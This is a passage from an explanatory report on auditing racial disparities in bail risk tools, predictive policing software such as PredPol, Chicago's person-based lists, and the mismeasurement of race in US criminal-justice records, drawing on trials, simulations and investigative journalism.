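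Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the experiment's design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered new cases in sequence. The court official deciding bail received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation only if the case number was even. The official usually chose between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail.

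Their early analysis covered 1,891 people's first arrests in the first year. The counts for men allow a simple comparison.

| Share of men given cash bail | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 105 of 366 = 28.7% | 110 of 368 = 29.9% |
| White | 92 of 381 = 24.1% | 100 of 376 = 26.6% |
| Gap | 4.5 points | 3.3 points |

The gap narrowed by 1.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 10 points to a widening of about 8. The early data therefore could not rule out an effect almost as large as the racial difference in Kentucky.

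Imai and colleagues also compared men of similar risk; there were too few women to analyse by race. They estimated which arrestees would not offend whatever the judge decided, which would offend whatever the judge decided, and which would offend only if bail was too low. Within each category, showing the judge the PSA had no statistically significant effect on the racial gap. The researchers assumed that the records contain everything relevant that the judge knew, although defence lawyers sometimes mentioned jobs and family ties that the records omit. Allowing for modest amounts of such hidden information changed the results little.

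*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares errors without that assumption. Random assignment makes the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance, though nobody knows what that share is. If the share correctly given a signature bond rises, the share given cash bail unnecessarily must therefore fall by the same amount. In the early counts, 494 of 943 people without the PSA (52.4%) and 503 of 948 with it (53.1%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although the number of such decisions in each half is unknown. Chance could easily explain a change that small.

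They found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy from seeing the PSA, either overall or for white or non-white arrestees. When the judge did not see the PSA, the judge's decisions differed from its recommendations in about 30% of cases, and the recommendation was harsher in most of these. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Always following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. The judge's overrides in this court were probably protecting some non-white defendants, the opposite of what overrides did across Kentucky.

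*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), which reports the final results, found modest changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But the PSA had no significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without.

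Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If that 5% were spread evenly, moving 13 more of every 100 high scorers from a signature bond to cash bail would prevent misconduct by fewer than one person. If they are right, even a much better tool would have had little effect on crime or missed court dates.

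### Three gaps to report separately

Taken together, these studies suggest that an audit should report racial gaps at three stages.

| Stage | What to compare by race | Result from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The share whom the tool recommends for lenient treatment | Kentucky: 3.3 points if judges had always followed the recommendation |
| Decisions given the score | Decisions about people with the same score or risk level | Kentucky: about 10 points among low- and moderate-risk defendants |
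| Final outcomes | Days in jail, convictions, missed court dates and new arrests | Dane County: no significant change from showing the PSA |

An audit that measures only release rates can miss racial gaps that offset each other. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants, and judges override it until they release 75% of each group. The release rates would be equal, but the tool's gap would reappear if a new judge followed its recommendations more closely. The two gaps also need different remedies. A gap in scores calls for a different tool or cut-off, while a gap in overrides might call for requiring judges to give written reasons or sending them regular feedback.

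Studies need to measure final outcomes separately because a bail decision doesn't determine who stays in jail. In Dane County, some people paid cash bail and went home, while others with signature bonds stayed in jail because immigration or other authorities had asked for them. McKay describes Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018 on drug and gun charges. If Black defendants have less money on average, identical bail amounts will keep a larger share of them in jail, and a comparison of bail decisions won't show that difference.

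### What one county's trial cannot show

Studies in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County all found that scores or recommendations changed some decisions and that judges kept much of their discretion. Kentucky's recommendation widened the racial gap, but Dane County's trial found no effect on it.

Both results could be correct. Most of Kentucky's gap came from differences between judges in different places, and a trial inside one county has almost none of that variation. If Wisconsin adopted the PSA statewide and judges in Milwaukee ignored it while rural judges followed its lenient recommendations, the state could develop a racial gap that the Dane County trial could not have detected. The interventions also differed, because Kentucky's was a statute that recommended leniency for nine in ten defendants, while Dane County's recommendations could be lenient or harsh and had no such political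 backing.

The trial may also understate the effect of adopting a tool, because it compared the same court with and without the score. Officials who see the PSA in half their cases may learn which facts it counts and apply that knowledge to the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the estimated effect changes when some cases go to other judges who respond differently. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) addresses repeat arrests, which the early analyses left out. People enter the trial a second time only if they are arrested again, which the first bail decision may have influenced, so those who return are not a random sample.

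*Triage Score* (2026) draws on a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made their decisions online from written files. The researchers obtained the same files, including the police affidavits, so they have far less reason than in Dane County to worry that a judge knew something they did not.

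## Audits of predictive policing

Place-based patrol software is harder to audit for racial equity than bail decisions, for which a researcher can list each defendant's race and outcome. PredPol, for example, marks squares on a map, 500 feet on a side, where officers should spend their spare time during a shift. An auditor can use census data to count who lives nearby, but the people whom officers stop there may live elsewhere, and some squares cover only a car park or a stretch of main road. A failed forecast is also hard to recognise, because when officers patrol a square and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred a burglar.

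Forecasts also change the data used in later forecasts. Officers find drug possession, for example, mostly where they look for it, and what they find enters the records that the software uses the next day.

### How equal neighbourhoods drift apart

In an invented example, neighbourhoods A and B have the same amount of crime. Police patrolled A slightly more last year, so their records show 55 incidents in A and 45 in B. The department has 100 patrol hours a week and sends 80 of them to whichever area has more incidents on record. In each area, officers discover one incident for every 10 hours of patrol, and residents report five a week. The records therefore grow by 13 incidents a week in A and seven in B.

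| | Start | After 10 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents on record in A | 55 | 185 | 731 |
| Incidents on record in B | 45 | 115 | 409 |
| A's share | 55% | 62% | 64% |
| A's share if only officers' discoveries count | 55% | 68% | 76% |

Each week's records seem to confirm the forecast. An auditor who had only these totals would conclude that area A was more dangerous. To check this, the auditor would need separate logs of forecasts, patrol time, stops and crimes that the public reported.

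| Logged over 52 weeks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks in which the forecast ranked the area first | 52 | 0 |
| Patrol hours | 4,160 | 1,040 |
| Stops, at one every two hours | 2,080 | 520 |
| Incidents that officers discovered | 416 | 104 |
| Crimes that the public reported | 260 | 260 |

Officers made 10 discoveries per 100 hours in both areas, and residents reported the same number of crimes, so the difference in the records comes from how much police patrolled each area. Stop records show which racial groups the extra patrols burden, provided officers record the race of each person they stop. The discovery rate and the public reports can both mislead, because the first depends on what officers choose to look for and the second on whether residents call the police.

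### Simulated patrols

Nobody has a complete record of crime to compare with police data, so researchers have often simulated one. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) combined a synthetic population of Oakland, California, with a national survey of drug use. They estimated that drug use varied little across the city. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

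Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity arose without feedback, because the forecasts reproduced the skew in the police records. To add feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in every targeted square, and the forecasts grew steadily more concentrated on those squares. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation doesn't show how often extra patrols actually find extra crime.

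PredPol objected that it used crime reports rather than arrests and did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of drug use. That is a good reason, but it does not show how large the effect would be for burglary.

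*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how crime records and patrols affect each other. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents on record. If only the officer's discoveries are added to the record and both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck. For example, if the records begin with three incidents in one area and two in the other, the first area ends up with 60% of patrols on average, but a typical run misses that average by about 20 points. If the crime rates differ even slightly, such as a 10% chance of finding crime in one area and 11% in the other, the higher-crime area's share of patrols approaches 100%.

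Counting crimes that residents report, as well as those police discover, can greatly reduce errors in where predictive policing sends patrols. Ensign and colleagues modelled two Oakland areas where the busier one would get 57% of patrols if they were divided according to estimated crime. When the model used only crimes that police discovered, it sent 100% of patrols there. Their formula gives about 60% if reports and discoveries have equal weight, and the error falls to a fraction of a percentage point if discoveries get only 6% of the weight. A weight that low may be realistic for many crimes. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses made around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene made about 6%. A runaway feedback loop is therefore a serious danger for drug possession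 and a much smaller one for burglary, as long as residents of different areas report crime equally often.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that does not require access to the software's code. If a department sends officers to area A 90% of the time and to area B 10% of the time, it discards 90% of the incidents they find in A and 10% of those in B. Two areas with equal crime then add the same number of incidents to the record. In simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the correct split, though they remained noisy. To use the method, a department would need to know where its officers had gone.

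These models also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer will be recorded in a targeted square, and the software may start sending officers elsewhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, warns that the bias could reverse direction over longer periods. Real patrols can deter crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a trial in Pittsburgh that forecast serious violence, partly because reports of it depend less on whether police are nearby. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

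### Crimes that victims do not report

Vendors often defend their forecasts by pointing out that the data come from victims. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested that defence in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 people there measured crime in each of 19 districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

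Differences in how often victims report crimes can reverse the ranking of two districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime and 13% of those victims reported it, producing about 23 reports per 1,000 residents. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported the crime, producing about 36 reports per 1,000. Kennedy therefore has the higher crime rate in police data, although its residents were less likely to be victims.

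The researchers simulated six years of crime, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes, and had it pick 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots a day. Usaquén received only 20% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy received 126%. A square in another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to pick it. This bias arises without feedback, because police behaviour did not influence the data.

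Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the correct figure, but often marked the wrong squares, because it raised the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor. A full correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. US auditors have even less data, since the national victimisation survey publishes no figures for neighbourhoods.

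The Bogotá study compares districts, not races, and forecasts in an American city could either overstate or understate crime in Black neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. If that pattern held for other crimes, forecasts might overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods because residents there report a larger share of it. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method for flagging areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas, so that they can be examined more closely. The method does not estimate how much crime goes unreported.

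### PredPol's leaked forecasts

The simulations used PredPol's published formula. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, instead studied the forecasts that police received. It worked with Gizmodo, which had found millions of these forecasts on an unsecured web server. The final dataset contained 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021.

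The reporters counted the forecasts in every census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They compared residents of the 5% of block groups with the most forecasts to residents of the whole jurisdiction. The most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents in 32 of the 38 places, and a larger share of white residents in only eight. On average, the Black share in these areas was 28% higher than in the jurisdiction, and the white share was 17% lower.

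The relationship was weaker when all block groups were included. The median correlation between forecasts and population share was 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for white residents, so race alone poorly predicted how many forecasts an ordinary neighbourhood received. The disparity was clearest at the extremes. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 forecasts in nearly two years, though the company said the department had set up too many shifts.

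Block groups are also much larger than PredPol's squares, which are about the size of a city block. The reporters checked 135 block groups whose racial makeup had changed little since the 2010 census, the latest with figures for single blocks. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher Black or Latino share than the typical block nearby. About half would by chance, so using block groups may have hidden some of the disparity. But the 135 were only 2% of all the block groups.

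Elsewhere the census comparison failed because it treated forecasts as being about local residents, who may not have been the people officers would meet at the forecast locations. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts fell on shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many were for drunk driving and traffic on main roads.

PredPol's chief executive replied that areas received more forecasts because their residents reported more crime. Jesse Singal's article *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* also argues that predicting more crime in Black and poor neighbourhoods does not show that the software perpetuates bias. This objection has force because the audit measured something like a flag rate without a base rate, so it could not show whether the forecasts exceeded actual crime. The company's reply has a similar gap,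 because the Bogotá simulation shows how far reported crime can differ from actual crime. The reply also does not cover every use of the software, since PredPol produced nearly 9,600 drug forecasts for Piscataway despite advising departments against forecasting crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

The Markup could not determine what officers did with the forecasts. It made more than 100 public records requests, but nearly every department refused to release its logs of patrol time. Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied records showing responses to less than 2% of forecasts, but outsiders cannot tell whether officers ignored the rest or failed to log their visits.

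PredPol's founders also had evidence of a disparity. A 2018 study led by one of them estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap that made the forecasts somewhat less accurate, but they thought the altered version might still forecast better than people do. The company did not adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. In a disparate impact case, that version would be an obvious candidate for a less discriminatory alternative.

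### The Los Angeles trial

The best evidence on arrests comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the software and a crime analyst each marked 20 squares on a map of each division, and officers received one of the two maps at random. They did not know whether the software or the analyst had drawn it. Both maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Mohler et al. (2015) reported that the software's squares captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'.

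*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) then compared arrests by race. This table adds up the paper's counts for the three divisions. North Hollywood's counts are adjusted because the software's maps were used there on fewer days.

| | All arrests, analyst's map | All arrests, software's map | Inside the squares, analyst's map | Inside the squares, software's map |
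|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,470 | 5,325 | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 41% | 41% | 49% | 56% |
| Latino | 45% | 46% | 40% | 34% |
| White | 14% | 13% | 12% | 10% |

The racial shares of arrests barely changed across the divisions. But only 3% to 6% of the arrests were inside the squares, so even a large effect there would hardly change the overall figures. Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the greater amount of crime there, since arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

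The Black share of arrests inside the squares rose by 7 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of about 17. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large change across whole divisions, but much weaker evidence about the squares.

Arrests also capture little of what police do. Only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, which numbered about 1.5 million a year, were arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that stops and searches could have increased without more arrests, though they think it unlikely. The trial also could not easily detect a feedback loop, because the maps alternated from day to day and whatever officers recorded on a software day was also available to the analyst afterwards. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two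 of the three authors co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The Markup found a racial disparity in PredPol's forecasts, and the Los Angeles trial found none in arrests. Both can be right, because The Markup compared targeted neighbourhoods with the rest of the city, while the trial compared the software with a human analyst. Suppose a city is 30% Black, and the analyst and the software both choose patrol areas where 60% of residents are Black. A trial would find no difference between the two, but a comparison with census data would show that the Black share of residents in those areas is twice the city's. A police chief choosing between an analyst and the software needs the trial's result, but a resident who asks why patrols keep coming to one street needs the census comparison.

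Neither study measured how sending police a forecast for a square affects what happens there. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) did so in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes they wanted PredPol to forecast, which changed the map. The software kept producing the old map in the background, but officers no longer saw it. Jabri compared squares that officers received before the change with similar squares that appeared only on the hidden map after it, adjusting for each square's usual level of crime and its recent incidents.

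Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 squares, or nearly 30%, with no sign that it had moved to nearby areas. Arrests of white people for serious violence also fell, but arrests of Black people did not, so the racial gap widened. The evidence for this was weak inside the squares (significant only at the 10% level) and stronger when Jabri included the surrounding area. Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted towards Black people, and officers have far more discretion over traffic stops.

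| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The Markup | The most-targeted neighbourhoods with the whole jurisdiction | Larger Black or Latino share in 32 of 38 places |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Days with the software's map and days with an analyst's | Nearly the same racial shares among all arrests |
| Jabri | Squares that police received and similar squares that they did not | Less serious crime, but a wider racial gap in some arrests |

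Jabri's study also provides empirical evidence about feedback. Shots-fired calls, one of the inputs to the forecasts, rose in squares whose forecasts police received, while the serious crimes among the inputs fell. The same patrol could therefore raise a square's future forecast by increasing shots-fired calls and lower it by reducing serious crimes. However, Jabri had no data on patrol time, so the study measures the effect of delivering a forecast, whether or not officers acted on it.

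### Lists of people

Person-based tools avoid the problem of the map square, because police usually know the race of everyone on a list. But police attention can still make a forecast appear to come true. In *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes the blog mathbabe, objected that Chicago's police arrested people on their list and then cited those arrests as proof of the list's accuracy.

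Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the 2013 pilot of Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people. They matched the people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and compared the two groups on five measures of gun violence. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have identified some people who went on to shoot others. Officers may also have used it as a list of suspects. An auditor could not separate these explanations using arrest records alone, and would need to know whether each investigation began with evidence from the shooting or with the list.

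The evaluation did not test for racial disparity. In 2017 the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a later version of the database and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no violent record. That figure describes the makeup of the highest-scoring group, not the share of each racial group that received high scores. An audit would also need the number of people of each race whom the police had scored, and how many of them later shot someone or were shot.

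Police contacts are just as important to audit. The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that deputies in Pasco County, Florida, had made more than 12,500 checks on people whom the sheriff's office expected to commit crimes. At least one in ten of those people were minors, many with only one or two previous arrests. With a log of such checks, an auditor could test whether deputies visited Black people more often than white people with the same score, much as researchers compare judges' decisions about defendants with the same risk level.

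### Tools in use in 2026

Several of the tools in these studies have disappeared. Chicago dropped its list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which already owned HunchLab, took over parts of the business.

The United States has no official national register of police forecasting software, so outsiders cannot reliably count the departments using it in 2026. Its use is still a policy question, and the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) discusses what departments should consider before adopting place-based or person-based tools. The 2026 studies of Baltimore patrols and of crime reporting use crime records, and neither audits a commercial product's live forecasts.

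Researchers can also use forecasting to examine the police. The developers of a Chicago crime-prediction algorithm used it to show "enforcement bias", their term for police patrolling or making arrests unevenly across neighbourhoods. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed people in the Chicago area about that finding for *Evidence of What, for Whom?* and report widespread disagreement over how to respond to evidence of algorithmic bias.

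## How criminal-justice records leave out or misstate race

Audits of scores, bail decisions and police lists need each person's race, which usually comes from a label that someone typed into a record. ProPublica, for instance, compared COMPAS scores by race using the Broward County sheriff's labels. Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of the reporters how the county had decided who was Black and who was white, and he did not know (*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2019). Police forces may use a person's own answer, an existing state record or an employee's impression, and the same person's label can differ between records in one jurisdiction.

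The same uncertainty affects *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, the study of arrests in Harris County, Texas. It could not establish whether the people in its court data had reported their own race, and the database's creators had estimated who was Hispanic.

### From the arrest to the prison file

To find out how these labels arise, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) read five sets of official guidelines and interviewed seven people who knew how justice agencies keep records for *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. Race usually enters the records through the police incident report, in which the arresting officer describes the suspect soon after the arrest. Jails, prosecutors and courts receive that report and tend to treat it as the official account.

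Officers may also copy race from a document. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that state troopers took it from driver's licences. But *Not so black and white* (Luh, 2022) describes the same troopers as relying on their own judgement, and adds that the state's licence data do not include race. An auditor may have to ask an agency how its officers record race, and may get differing answers.

Errors in recorded race tend to go uncorrected because records pass in one direction, from police to courts to prisons. Court staff have little use for race, since acting on it could violate civil rights law, so nobody checks the field. Anyone who notices a mistake must file formal paperwork on top of their normal work. Prosecutors have another reason not to correct it, because a correction contradicts the incident report, and a defence lawyer could use the contradiction to suggest that police arrested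 the wrong person.

Prisons have more reason to record race accurately. Staff interview new inmates and want to keep rival gangs apart, and gangs often form along racial lines. Prisons also run their own databases, so staff can change an inmate's recorded race without going to court. This account comes from seven interviews, which cannot represent the whole country, but it fits the error rates that Finlay and colleagues later measured.

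### Comparing justice records with the census

The researchers linked court records from 10 states and prison records from 14, covering 2000 to 2019, to the 2000 and 2010 censuses and a Census Bureau file based on Social Security records. In the census and Social Security data, people mostly report their own race or a relative reports it for them. The researchers left out census answers from jails and prisons, which staff may have supplied. If a person's answers differed, they used the most common one. If answers tied, they chose Hispanic first, then smaller racial groups before larger ones.

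The justice system's label disagreed with the census-based one for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates.

| Group in the census-based data | Share with the same label in court records | Share with the same label in prison records |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 97% |
| Black | 97% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 67% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 38% | 50% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28% | 24% |

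Hispanic people account for nearly two-thirds of the mismatches in court records and about three-fifths of those in prison records. Agencies most often label these people white. When a court labels someone Hispanic, the label matches the census-based data 94% of the time, so the problem is that courts use the label too rarely. About 16% of the defendants whom courts labelled white were Hispanic in the census-based data.

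Some mismatches could come from linking a court record to the wrong person. Finlay and colleagues checked this by comparing sex, which agreed for more than 98% of both men and women, but this is limited evidence because the linking procedure itself uses sex. A better check uses Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, whose applicants usually report their own race. Medicaid labels agreed with the census-based ones for 91% to 92% of people. Agreement for courts was much lower, at 83%, so bad links probably explain little of the mismatch in court records. Agreement for prisons was 90%, only slightly below the Medicaid figure.

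The study could not link people without a Social Security or taxpayer number. Many undocumented immigrants, who are disproportionately Hispanic, have neither, so the figures do not show how well the records describe them.

### When Hispanic people count as white

Some agencies have no way to record that a person is Hispanic. Federal standards have long required federal agencies to collect Hispanic ethnicity, preferably by asking the person, but state and local agencies do not have to follow those standards. Prison systems in Minnesota, Missouri, Montana, Ohio and Vermont gave Finlay and colleagues data on race but not on ethnicity. *Why Are Jails Still Failing to Accurately Track Race and Ethnicity?* (Rodriguez, 2021) cites an Urban Institute count in which 40 states reported race in arrest records and only 15 reported ethnicity.

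Even in Florida, which has a large Hispanic population, courts and prisons label only a minority of Hispanic people as Hispanic. Broward County's sheriff used a Hispanic label, but some of the defendants listed as white in ProPublica's audit may still have been Hispanic.

Rodriguez points out that counting Latinos as white also obscures the gap between Black and white people. In a hypothetical example, a court detains 30% of white defendants, 45% of Hispanic defendants and 50% of Black defendants. Its records have no Hispanic category, and 16% of the people it records as white are Hispanic, the same share as in the ten states' court records.

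| Defendants | Number | Detained | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 840 | 252 | 30% |
| Hispanic, recorded as white | 160 | 72 | 45% |
| Everyone recorded as white | 1,000 | 324 | 32.4% |
| Black | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The true gap between Black and white defendants is 20 percentage points, but an auditor using the court's labels would measure 17.6. The error in the white rate follows a simple rule:

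error = share of the "white" group who are Hispanic × (Hispanic rate − white rate)

In this example, the mislabelling narrows the measured gap between Black and white defendants by 0.16 × 15, or 2.4 points. The same rule applies to flag rates. If the court detained Hispanic and white defendants at the same rate, the mislabelling would not change the gap between Black and white defendants. If it detained Hispanic defendants less often than white defendants, the measured gap would be too wide. The auditor would also miss the 15-point gap between Hispanic and white defendants.

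Misrecorded ethnicity can also distort comparisons between places. Suppose a neighbouring county detains each group at the same rates as the first county, but Hispanic people make up 40% of those it records as white. Its measured gap would be 14 points, so it would look fairer than the first county. If it then began to record ethnicity properly, the gap would rise to 20 points without any change in how judges behaved. An auditor who sees a sudden change should therefore check whether the agency changed its forms.

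### Corrected imprisonment rates

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which publishes national prison figures, already adjusts for inaccurate race labels. It divides the prison systems' totals by race to match surveys from 2004 and 2016 in which prisoners reported their own race. Finlay and colleagues instead started with the prison systems' own counts by race and moved a share of each group according to the errors they had measured. In the 2019 counts, for example, they moved 8% of the prisoners labelled white and 4% of those labelled Black to the Hispanic group.

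| Prisoners in 2018 | Bureau of Justice Statistics | Finlay and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 430,500 | 516,381 | +20% |
| Black | 461,500 | 541,163 | +17% |

From 2010 onward, the imprisonment rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives was on average about 45% higher than the official rate. The Hispanic rate barely changed.

Moving people out of the white and Black groups produced higher totals for both, mostly because of how multiracial prisoners are counted. In the 2016 survey, 11.3% of state prisoners said they belonged to two or more races, up from 3.3% in 2004, and the Bureau does not publish a count for them. The census-based data put only 0.4% of prisoners in a multiracial or "other" category.

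Finlay and colleagues argue that the survey figures are implausible because they imply that multiracial adults go to prison at more than three times the rate of Black adults, although multiracial adults are closer to white and Hispanic adults in education, earnings and family structure. The survey also sampled only some prisons, and 30% of the inmates approached did not respond. These are good reasons to doubt the official series. But the census answers date from 2000 and 2010, so part of the difference may come from prisoners who described themselves differently by 2016.

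For a racial equity audit, the effect on the comparison between groups matters as much as the effect on the totals. The white and Black counts rise by similar proportions, so the ratio of the Black imprisonment rate to the white rate falls by only about 2%.

### Errors that officers make on purpose

An officer who worries about appearing biased has a reason to record the wrong race. Many agencies publish each race's hit rate, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. A low hit rate for Hispanic drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker evidence, although differences in risk can also cause this.

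Suppose a trooper searches 100 white drivers and finds contraband on 40, then searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds it on 30. The hit rates are 40% and 30%. If the trooper records 20 of the Hispanic drivers who had no contraband as white, the Hispanic hit rate rises to 38% (30 of 80) and the white hit rate falls to 33% (40 of 120). The trooper then appears to search white drivers on weaker evidence than Hispanic drivers.

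Texas traffic records seem to have listed Hispanic drivers as white. In 2015 Brian Collister, a reporter at the television station KXAN, reviewed 16 million traffic citations. Four of the five most common surnames among drivers recorded as white sounded Hispanic, according to Poynter (2016). The state's public safety department first blamed a computer glitch. In *Finding Errors in Texas Data*, Collister recalls that the department's director later conceded, "You were right, and we were wrong."

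Luh tested whether troopers deliberately recorded the wrong race for drivers, using records of highway searches from 2010 to 2015. Luh identified likely Hispanic drivers from their surnames and home ZIP codes. In about 26% of searches of these drivers, the trooper had recorded another race. Troopers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to record the wrong race when a search found nothing. Honest mistakes, such as misjudging a driver's race in poor light, should be equally common whether or not a search finds anything.

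Part of the difference in recording errors between successful and failed searches has an innocent explanation. A successful search often leads to an arrest, which gives the trooper more time with the driver and more paperwork, and so more chances to notice a mistake. But a change in the data after November 2015, when the department began requiring troopers to ask drivers their race, strengthens the case for deliberate misreporting. Among the troopers Luh had rated most biased, the recorded hit rate for Hispanic drivers fell by 10 percentage points relative to that of unbiased colleagues.

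The 2.3-point difference is small compared with the 26% of searches with a mismatch, so most of the wrong labels probably had other causes. Luh's method cannot detect a trooper who records every Hispanic driver as white, because that trooper's errors would not depend on what the search found.

The problem extends beyond Texas. ProPublica investigated traffic tickets in Louisiana with a local radio newsroom and quoted the political scientist Frank Baumgartner as saying, "If everybody's white, there can't be any racial bias."

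### Which race an audit needs

Whether a race label is wrong depends on what the audit is for. Hanna and colleagues adapt a sociologist's table that matches measures of race to the research questions they suit. The table pairs studies of discrimination with the race that other people perceive, and studies of population change or disease rates with the race that people choose on a form.

Perceived race is suitable for testing how officials treat people, because officers react to what they see. In *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, Gera and Pierson (2024) used disagreements between officers about drivers' race to run such a test. They analyzed state patrol stops in Arizona, Colorado and Texas, after confirming with all three agencies that the race labels reflected officers' perceptions. Among drivers stopped more than once, 9% had inconsistent labels. They then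 followed 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as white at some stops and Hispanic at others.

The same driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic, a difference equal to about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7%. Comparing drivers with themselves rules out explanations based on traits that stay the same from stop to stop. The difference also remained after adjusting for the place and time of the stop and, in a separate check, for the officer. The search may instead have led some officers to see the driver as Hispanic, but Gera and Pierson note that this would also be a troubling bias.

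Self-identified race would have been useless for this test, since most drivers would give the same answer at every stop. The Texas rule that troopers must ask drivers their race makes the counts more accurate, but if the driver's answer replaces the trooper's impression, an auditor can no longer tell what race the trooper perceived.

Self-identified race is better for counting the burden on a group. A group's jail rate is its number of people in jail divided by its number of residents, and the resident figures come from a census in which people mostly report their own race. If a jail records a Hispanic man as white, he adds to the white jail count but remains in the Hispanic population count, which makes the white rate too high and the Hispanic rate too low. Huq's net-burden test, which includes harm to relatives and neighbours, also depends on the community a person belongs to, and the person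 probably knows that better than an arresting officer.

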